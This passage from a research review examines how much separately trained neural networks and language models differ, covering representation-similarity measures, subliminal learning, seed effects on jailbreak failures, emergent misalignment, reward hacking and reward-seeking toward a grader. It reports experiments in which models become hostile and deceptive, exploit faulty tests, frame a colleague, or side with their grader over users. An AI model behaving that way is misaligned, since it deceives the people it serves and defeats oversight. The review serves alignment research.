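The simplest approach is to look for each unit's counterpart in another network. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers from different initial weights, with accuracies from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, they found the unit in the same layer of another whose activity on the same photographs correlated most strongly with its own. The best matches had correlations near 1, and the worst were around 0.3.

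A unit with no counterpart in another network may still encode information that the other network has. For example, one network might encode faces with six units and another with five, leaving one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues found that small groups of units in different networks often encoded the same information even though the individual units did not match.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did a similar comparison with five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They recorded each neuron's activity on 100 million tokens and found its highest correlation with any neuron in another copy. They then subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that copy's neurons, and averaged the difference over the other four copies. They called a neuron universal if this average was above 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304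 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified in the medium-sized GPT-2, and 4.16% did in the small version.

The cutoff of 0.5 is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the neurons above it often had a clear role, such as activating just after a comma or in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing universal neurons made a model's predictions significantly worse, and that over 80% of them were still universal at later stages of training. We can infer little about the rest of the representation from the low percentages of universal neurons, because this method misses anything that a network spreads over many neurons.

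### Comparing patterns instead of units

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids matching units altogether. It measures how similar each pair of inputs looks to one network, does the same for the other network, and compares the two sets of similarities. Here is an invented example with three inputs and three tiny networks:

| Input | Network A | Network B, unit 1 | Network B, unit 2 | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
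| Cat | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2 |
| Dog | −1 | −3 | −4 | −1 |
| Truck | 2 | 6 | 8 | −1 |

Each unit's activity averages zero, which is what "centered" means. To get the similarity of two inputs, we multiply their activities unit by unit and add up the products. In Network A, cat and dog have a similarity of (−1) × (−1) = 1, and cat and truck have −2. In Network B, the same pairs have 9 + 16 = 25 and −18 − 32 = −50. If *K*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of inputs *i* and *j* in one network and *L*<sub>ij</sub> is their similarity in the other, then

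CKA = Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub>*L*<sub>ij</sub> / √(Σ *K*<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup> × Σ *L*<sub>ij</sub><sup>2</sup>)

where each sum covers all nine combinations of inputs. Every similarity in Network B is 25 times the one in Network A, so their CKA is 1, although they have different numbers of units. Network C groups the dog with the truck instead of the cat. Its CKA with Network A is 9/√(36 × 36) = 0.25.

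CKA ignores the order of the units and any rotation or overall rescaling of their activity. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most, so a difference in a direction with little variation hardly lowers the score, even if the network's behavior depends on it.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) tested CKA on ten image classifiers with the same architecture and different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one in the same position. This was true 99.3% of the time with CKA, and between 1.4% and 15.1% of the time with several older measures. Earlier work had suggested that the middle layers of separately trained networks had little in common, but this result suggests that the finding came from flaws in the measures.

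The networks still shared only part of their representations. In one late layer with 64 units, Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks shared only about 10 directions of activity, the same as the number of categories they had to tell apart.

Model stitching, which researchers also used on the 100 BERTs, tests whether one network can use another's representation. It joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of the other. Unlike those BERTs, networks with separate origins normally need a small connecting layer at the join. Researchers train only this layer and then measure how well the combined network does the task. Stitching does not detect differences that the connecting layer can undo, or information that the second network does not need.

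The result of stitching two networks together can depend on which one supplies the early layers. Brown and colleagues stitched together small language models with two different activation functions, one designed to make networks easier to interpret. The hybrids did worse when the more interpretable model supplied the early layers, perhaps because its representation held less information.

A third measure, nearest-neighbor overlap, asks whether two networks agree about which inputs are most alike. For each input, researchers find the *k* most similar other inputs according to each network:

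overlap = average over all inputs of (neighbors that both networks chose / *k*)

If *k* is 10 and the networks share four neighbors for a typical photograph, the overlap is about 0.4. This measure ignores how far away the neighbors are and how a network arranges the inputs outside these small groups.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training objective and kind of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On this view, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, and networks that learn enough from either will represent that world.

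"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models by measuring how much each image's nearest neighbors overlapped from one model to another. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. The paper also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbors overlapped with those of the vision models.

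However, the overlap between vision and language models only reached 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different networks to converge on the same representations. Every task a model has to do rules out some representations, so fewer remain as the number of tasks grows. A larger model is also more likely to be able to form the best representation, if there is one, and may have a stronger bias toward simple solutions. The paper also proves that, in an idealized world, certain learning methods arrive at the same similarities between events whether they observe them through pictures, words or something else. The proof requires each kind of observation to preserve all the information about an event, which real pictures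 and captions do not do. For example, it is hard to imagine a photograph that means "I believe in the freedom of speech."

These models differ in much more than their seed. If they all converge, runs that differ only in their seed should converge too.

### Coarse agreement and disagreement in detail

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent convergence was a statistical artifact. CKA gives even unrelated representations a positive score when the networks have many units and the test has few inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also look more alike, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers and a deeper model has more layers to try. To correct for both effects, Gröger et al. repeatedly paired the pictures with the wrong captions and counted only the similarity beyond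 what these random pairings produced.

The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations are becoming more similar in which inputs they place close together, but not in the distances between inputs.

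Even this agreement may be coarse. In a small collection, a picture may have the same nearest neighbor in two models because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger one, the nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make of car for a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the overlap between a vision model's neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors compared was kept at 1% of the collection. The paper also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones, though better at reasoning, were no longer becoming more like vision models.

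Others dispute how to read these results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the inputs into a single network using the shortest links. Better models agreed more about which inputs were linked, even after the correction, but much less about the lengths of the links. The paper interpreted this as evidence that models agree on a larger scale than small neighborhoods. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that about 88% of the links two models shared joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the older one.

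Shi and colleagues also criticize the correction. For one family of language models, it changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop without comparing the language models with any vision model. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the original trend kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

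The disagreement is partly about what "the same" means. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations align "overwhelming", but notes that alignment is linked to performance only when it is measured by nearest-neighbor overlap.

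The comparisons most relevant to seeds are between models that learned from the same kind of data. In the larger collections, pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models detailed descriptions of pictures within a single category. The models largely agreed on which pictures were most alike, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, so most of the disagreement in detail was between vision and language. Two runs of the same language model would presumably agree at least as well as two models from different families.

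Studies that compare seeds directly are smaller. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four seeds of a small language model and found "an astonishing degree of universality" in their large-scale structure. The seeds also differed in details that the researchers did not explain. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple mathematical model, the training procedure determines whether distances match between runs, but several of their predictions failed on real networks that did not meet the theory's assumptions.

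### Seeds of the model and seeds of the tool

Researchers often study a language model's representations with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that learns to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. Ideally, each feature has a recognizable meaning, such as "medical text". The autoencoder has its own training seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, kept the language model fixed and changed only the autoencoder's seed. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared with both seeds. Both autoencoders were trained on the same Llama model, so this is not evidence that two training runs of Llama would differ.

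Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear when an autoencoder is retrained carry most of the information. The others have little effect individually, but they reflect structure that every autoencoder finds but divides up differently. If a feature appears in one run of a language model but not another, researchers first need to check how often it disappears when they retrain only the autoencoder.

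### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Similarity measures can miss odd associations inside a network, such as a link between cats and certain numbers. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, depends on associations of this kind. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue thousands of number sequences.
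2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining sequences without showing it the instruction.
4. They ask the student for its favorite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

As *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recounts, Cloud and colleagues' explanation of subliminal learning relies on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. When they do, training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves its other behavior toward the teacher's. A student with different starting weights would learn to produce the same numbers through different weight changes.

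Several experiments with different base models fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals between OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. For example, after training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo model, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student got better at counting letters by training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, but only if the two shared a base model. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, and a control without the skilled teacher scored 9.3%.

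A much larger dataset produced a weak effect across model families. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one seed, though smaller runs with two seeds showed the same gap.

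Model families differ in their data and architecture as well as their starting weights, so these results do not show which difference matters. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* varied these factors separately and found that a trait could pass between models without shared starting weights, data order, training text, model size or architecture. This finding contradicts *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which argues that shared starting weights are necessary because the relevant associations are close to random.

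The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually faded if the prompt changed between training and testing. By contrast, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that the effect does not depend on the add-on. That work used base models, whereas most of the other experiments used models already trained to chat.

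Subliminal learning thus gives mixed evidence about whether separate runs share such associations. It does clearly show that the same fine-tuning data can affect two models' preferences very differently, as with the Qwen and Llama students. But the teacher loved cats because researchers told it to, so none of these experiments shows which preferences a model would acquire without such an instruction.

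### Shared concepts and shared goals

Two runs could form identical representations and still produce networks with different goals, just as a con artist and a devoted daughter may understand an old man's wishes equally well. The difference could lie entirely in the final layer. If a network ranks plans by how much they would help its developers, reversing the sign of every weight in that layer would make it rank the most harmful plan first. The earlier layers would not change, so CKA and nearest-neighbor overlap between the two versions would be perfect at those layers.

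Training would quickly correct that change, because it ruins the network's ordinary answers. It would not tend to correct a change that affected only situations outside the training data. The 100 BERTs were a mild example, because their early layers were compatible even when their final layers used the information differently on unfamiliar sentences.

Hubinger's argument for deceptive alignment also gives us reason to expect shared representations, because Hubinger assumes that successful models differ in their goals but not in their knowledge. Strong evidence that different runs represent the world alike would support that assumption. That evidence would weaken premise 1, that runs end in different solutions, only if "solution" meant a representation.

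But convergence could also make the intended goal easier to reach. If every capable model that learns from human writing forms a similar concept of what people want, training only has to connect that concept to the model's choices rather than build the intended goal from nothing. Huh and colleagues' point about tasks gives some reason to expect this, because many tasks involving human language require understanding what somebody wants. They also describe evidence that language models trained only on text arrange colors much as people perceive them, and more closely as the models improve. Other human concepts might converge in the same way.

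This would strengthen Kirk's objection that an aligned model could adopt a representation that even a deceptive model needs. It would also weaken the counting argument, because the intended goal might be among the easiest for training to find.

How much this helps depends on which other concepts are equally easy to find. Models would presumably also converge on concepts of reward, approval and power, and training could connect any of these to a model's choices instead. A rough concept of what people want might also not be enough, since Hubinger objected that the model needs an exact specification of whose wishes count. None of the comparisons above specifically covered concepts of this kind.

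*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure in different models is not enough to establish what that structure represents. Two runs might group the same answers together because people want them, or because people approve of them. In most training examples, the answers people want are also the ones they approve of, so the runs could match almost perfectly without anyone knowing which concept they had learned. To find out, researchers would need examples where the two differ, such as flattering advice that the reader likes but would be better off without.

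## How alignment-relevant behavior varies between runs of language models

For safety, what a language model does matters more than which concepts it has: whether it refuses harmful requests, cheats on its tasks or deceives people. Several research teams have measured how much such behavior changes from one run to the next. Two models can get different scores for four reasons, and only the first two in this table have anything to do with training:

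| Source of difference | What changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | The base model | Pretrain several times on the same data, then fine-tune every base model in the same way |
| Fine-tuning seed | Mainly the order of the fine-tuning examples | Fine-tune one base model several times |
| Sampling of answers | The words that a finished model happens to choose | Put the same questions to one model again |
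| Evaluation noise | The test questions and the judge's verdicts | Have another judge score the same answers, or use other questions |

The judge is usually another language model, because there are too many answers for people to read.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on two sets of harmless questions and answers, using five seeds for each combination, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each resulting model fulfilled. Fine-tuning weakened refusals in all four combinations, by an amount that depended on the seed. Models from different seeds still differed when they always chose the most likely next word, which rules out sampling as the cause.

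With random word choice, the widest gap was between a model that fulfilled 73% of the requests and one that fulfilled 82%. Sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of about two points at most, so it probably does not explain the whole gap. But this was the widest gap among many comparisons, so the typical difference between seeds was smaller.

### 150 models from 75 pretraining runs

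Fraser and colleagues started every run from a finished model, so they could not measure the effect of pretraining. Chang and colleagues could measure it because they had three base models with different pretraining seeds for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of pretraining text and the rules for filtering and mixing it. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with a billion weights each.

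They collected 20 answers from each model to each of the 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that were not refusals. For every pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the two models' failure rates across the prompts. A high correlation means that the two models tend to fail often on the same prompts.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails half the time on some prompt, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Even two identical models would therefore not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

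corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρ<sub>a</sub> × ρ<sub>b</sub>)

Here *r* is the measured correlation between models *a* and *b*, and ρ is each model's reliability, meaning how well two separate sets of 20 answers from that model would correlate. Reliability was estimated by splitting a model's 20 answers into two sets of ten and correlating them. If the two sets correlate at 0.80, a standard adjustment for their smaller size gives a reliability of (2 × 0.80)/(1 + 0.80) = 0.89. If both models have this reliability and their measured correlation is 0.72, the corrected correlation is 0.72/0.89 = 0.81.

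The corrected averages were:

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, but not the same run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the fine-tuning seed hardly affected which prompts a model failed on. Changing the pretraining run had a much larger effect, and changing the data recipe as well added little. The order of these effects was the same in all 25 recipes. Safety training therefore seems to preserve a pattern that a model gets from its pretraining run.

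The seed alone does not determine that pattern, since reruns from the same seed correlated at only 0.844. Chang and colleagues also trained base models that shared only their initial weights or only their data order with an earlier run. Models built on these base models correlated at 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither.

A correlation of 0.811 is still high, partly because some requests are easy for almost any model to refuse and some jailbreaks work on almost any model. On a subset of 1,212 prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated these general effects for each model and subtracted them. The gap in correlation between pairs from the same run and pairs that shared only a recipe then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The remaining pattern was distinctive enough that they could use a model's failure rates to identify another model from the same pretraining run, among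 all 75 runs, every time. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still succeeded 98% of the time.

The practical difference can be small, though. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most often, a model from another run of the same recipe failed only about 7% less often.

The correlation also doesn't measure how often a model fails overall. If one model's failure rate were exactly double another's on every prompt, the two would correlate perfectly. When Chang and colleagues compared overall failure rates, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance, the base model within a recipe for 32%, and the fine-tuning seed for 19%. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. But the data clearly influence how often a model fails, even though they are little help in predicting which prompts it fails on. Chance also matters. When Chang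 and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the result contradicted, 23% of the time, the ranking based on all six models per recipe.

Spearman's correction removes sampling noise but not the judge's mistakes. The automatic judge missed many refusals, and an audit lowered the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. Two of the researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. By their labels, the correlation between models from the same run was still 0.156 higher than between models from different runs, before any noise correction. The judge's labels on the same answers gave a difference of 0.203, so the judge's mistakes may have exaggerated the difference but did not create it.

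This is some of the best evidence from language models for premise 1, that runs on the same data end in different solutions, because it separates the effect of the pretraining run from the three other sources of difference. It is weaker evidence for premise 2, that the data did not settle the difference. The safety data already contained jailbreaks, so many failures may be ordinary mistakes, like the one about the blurry cat, which more examples of the same kind would correct.

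All of these models are also small. With the main recipe, the gap between same-run and same-recipe pairs was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. These sizes cover too narrow a range to predict what happens in models hundreds of times larger. Repeating the study at larger sizes would be expensive. Chang and colleagues note that another team pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 hours of GPU time.

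### Equal refusals that further training separates

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how well their refusals survive more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text for roughly the last 1% of pretraining. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on unsafe draft answers with critiques and revisions. All six then had the same instruction training, which taught them to refuse harmful requests. Afterward, the web-text copy and the safety-text copy scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

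Lu and colleagues next trained the copies on pairs of better and worse answers to everyday requests. This lowered the web-text copy's refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0. Reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task produced a similar divergence between the copies.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned with three seeds, and the drops varied by less than a point, so fine-tuning seeds do not explain the gap. Those seeds did not vary the last stretch of pretraining. Chance events there could have contributed, but they are an unlikely explanation because the other four kinds of text gave little or no protection and the safety text helped only if it came last. The effect also appeared in a second model family. It nearly vanished when the final text was only a tiny fraction of a model's total training text.

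The data caused this difference, not the seed, but the result also matters for comparing runs. Tests after instruction training would have found the six copies nearly identical and missed a difference that the next stage of training brought out.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave hostile and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task. The training examples fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code) and a broad one (harm the user), much as the thneeb examples fit both color and shape.

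Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then looked for it in 12 open models, using two seeds for each. Because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, they also fine-tuned each model on secure code and measured how much worse the insecure-code version behaved. A judge scored each version's completions of 240 unfinished sentences from 0 to 10. Five models showed a statistically significant difference with at least one seed:

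| Model | Weights | Difference with first seed | Difference with second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

So the effect appeared with both seeds in two of the 12 models, with only one seed in three models, and with neither seed in the other seven. The three models with mixed results also behaved worse with the first seed, but not by enough to rule out chance, so their results don't show that one seed produced a misaligned model and the other an aligned one. Llama's 0.99 was almost as large as Qwen3-235B's 1.02, which did count as significant, so whether a model's results count as consistent depends partly on how noisy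 its scores are.

In all five models, the second seed gave the larger difference. If the seeds acted independently in each model, the same seed would give the larger difference in all five only one time in 16. Each seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, and some orders may encourage misalignment more than others.

The choice of model and the length of training mattered more than the seed. Both consistent models had over 200 billion parameters. Misalignment appeared late. With either seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment at step 8 of 40, though it had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. For Qwen3-235B, the seed affected when misalignment appeared. The last safe checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) was at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other.

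If both a narrow and a broad rule fit the examples, some runs might learn only the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice. They varied the learning schedule, which controls how much the weights change at each step, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss and also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest advantage they found shrank as they enlarged the evaluation sample, so noise probably accounted for much of it. They found no strong run with better alignment at a similar or lower loss.

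Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all cause emergent misalignment. Either way, the result is consistent with training reaching only some of the models that fit the data. They cite earlier work that found the broad solution easier to learn than the narrow one, which suggests that the narrow one exists but training rarely finds it. The runs produced similar, bad outcomes, as in Hubinger's low-path-dependence scenario. However, the search covered only one model, one dataset and a few learning schedules, which is a small sample of the ways to train a model.

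Superficial features of the training data, such as answer length, can strongly affect whether fine-tuning misaligns a model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, about 40 safe examples reversed this, and the second round of risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with answers of similar length, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

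Rao and colleagues changed the data, not the seed, and used only one base model, so their experiment does not measure variation between runs. It is still a reason to be cautious about results such as "two of 12", because a different set of insecure code, with longer or shorter answers, might have produced a different count.

### The run as the unit of analysis

Chance can matter more in reinforcement learning, because a model's early behavior affects what it later trains on. For example, a model may or may not stumble on reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned.

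Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to prevent this by first training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped the model would then learn to hack without also learning to misbehave in other ways. Next they used reinforcement learning on programming problems with faulty tests, which rewarded hacking. They did four runs with the model trained on the documents and five with the original model.

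The preparation increased misalignment instead of reducing it. On a combined measure of misalignment, the four prepared runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five ordinary runs between 0.25 and 0.36. A simpler method, telling models during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable, did work. Models that hacked under these instructions ended up about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack.

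Collecting more test answers from one run doesn't show how another run would have behaved, so Jose and Stastny also gave each run a single score and compared the nine scores. If the preparation made no difference, all 126 ways of dividing the scores into a group of four and a group of five would be equally likely. Only the actual division produces a difference this large between the groups, so *p* = 1/126, or 0.008.

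Nine runs divided in this way could not have given a smaller *p*-value. With fewer runs, the minimum is higher. *Why2Speak* used three runs for each of two reward rules. Six scores can be assigned to two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups gives an equally large difference. The smallest possible two-sided *p*-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 however different the groups are. In *Why2Speak*, scores varied more between runs than between rules, so the two groups were not clearly different anyway.

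Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also studied misalignment from reward hacking in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using two seeds for each of four models. They report that whether a model learned to hack did not depend on the seed. In their main experiment with synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack with both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did with either seed. How badly a model then behaved did vary with the seed. In a test where the model could benefit by framing a colleague for wrongdoing, the smaller Olmo model did so 65% of the time with one seed and 39% with the other.

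In a variant that also described the flaws in the prompt, the order reversed, with 44% for the first seed and 71% for the second, so neither seed was consistently worse. Golechha and colleagues chose by hand which checkpoint to test, aiming for just after hacking peaked, so some of these gaps may come from the choice of checkpoint rather than the seed.

An average over training runs can hide a minority of runs that behave badly. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on games in which two players do best by cooperating, but each can gain by taking advantage of the other. With standard reinforcement learning, every model they tried became greedy. They then trained one model on eight seeds with a method that also accounts for how a player's choices affect the other player's payoff. Two of the runs still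 ended in greedy play, while most of the others learned to cooperate with cooperative partners and punish greedy ones.

In a game about dividing up items, these eight runs earned an average of 109.8 points per round, while two greedy players would earn 82.5 each. If two of the runs earned the greedy payoff, the other six must have averaged about 119, so the overall average would describe neither group. For anyone deploying one of these models, the share of greedy runs matters more than the average. Changing the training method cut that share from all runs under the standard method to two in eight.

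Some results vary less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code through reinforcement learning, with three seeds for each setting. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most about half a percentage point for models with 32 billion weights, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. In other cases, though, runs differ in the skill they were trained for, and not only in side effects such as misalignment.

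*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with the same data and settings. Their accuracy differed by up to 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change to the data or method in the same project. The three resulting models always reasoned in Greek, and their reasoning averaged 132 to 152 words, but the share of responses without an answer in the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Agreement between runs on one measure is therefore a poor guide to their agreement on another. Reliably detecting the project's largest effect would take about 11 seeds per method, and detecting an effect half that size would take about 40.

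### Results that rest on one run

Few projects can afford to train with 11 seeds, and Fraser and colleagues write that researchers usually run such experiments only once because of the computing cost. The result of a single run reflects both the method and random variation, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Careful evaluation cannot reveal how much training runs vary if each model is trained only once on each dataset. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured emergent misalignment in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. To limit evaluation noise, they used 3,202 test items, ten answers to each open-ended question and two judges from different model families. They scored eight kinds of misbehavior separately and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. But they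 fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset, so their experiment cannot show whether two runs of the same model on the same dataset would also differ in this way.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained harmless controls with the same seed, and they argue that training randomness therefore cannot explain a difference between a misaligned model and its control. This claim is too strong, because the shared seed gives both runs the same order of questions, but the answers differ, so the weights start to diverge at the first update. After that, rounding errors and other small accidents can affect each run differently. The large differences they found are probably real, but using a shared seed does not replace doing a second run.

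Reports from AI developers can have the same limitation. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied how far the behavior of OpenAI's o3 model depended on what the model believed its grader would reward. They took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred one style of code and that someone else, such as the user or the developer, preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these claims. If the model follows the grader, the two copies will write code in different styles.

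The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the early ones did. In a test of honesty, the late checkpoint's willingness to break a promise also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. Reward-seeking is closer to scheming than a failure to refuse is, because Højmark and colleagues define it to include models that seek approval to protect some other goal. The definition also includes models that seek approval for its own sake, and the method does not distinguish between the two.

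All of the o3 checkpoints came from one run. Comparing them shows how that run developed, but they are not independent samples of what such training produces. A second run from the same starting point would help show whether this kind of reinforcement learning regularly makes a model side with its grader or just happened to do so in this run.

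## Whether scale and pretraining narrow the solutions that training reaches

Most seed comparisons so far used models much smaller than the ones people now rely on, and the differences between runs might shrink as models grow. More training data might also make runs more similar, because each new example rules out some solutions. Runs that start from the same pretrained weights have less left to learn, so chance has less effect on how they turn out.

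If size and data make runs agree, the data and the inductive bias largely determine the result, but runs that agree because of a shared starting point may only have inherited what they have in common.

### How seeds diverge and reconverge

A language model assigns a probability to every token (word or word fragment) that could come next. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these probabilities between seeds with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

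KL(*A*, *B*) = Σ *A*(*s*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*A*(*s*)/*B*(*s*))

Here *A*(*s*) and *B*(*s*) are the probabilities that two models give to token *s*, and the sum covers every possible token. Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", model A gives "mat" and "floor" a probability of 50% each, while model B gives them 25% and 75%. The divergence is 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.25) + 0.5 × log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.75), or about 0.21 bits. It would be zero if both models gave every token the same probability.

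Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and several thousand positions in a text. They used models with 14 million to 410 million weights, with five seeds for each size, and found four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Give every token about the same probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Rises quickly | Learn how common each token is |
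| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Falls quickly | Start to use the preceding words |
| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onward | Rises slowly, except in the smallest models | Get better at using patterns from earlier in the text |

The models' predictions improved throughout, even in the third phase. So for a while, each seed's predictions moved closer to real text and further from those of the other seeds. The models had agreed strongly at step 256 because they had learned little except word frequencies.

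Larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had started. By the end, seeds agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less well on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they disagreed more than they had before training, though they agreed before training only because untrained models treat all tokens alike.

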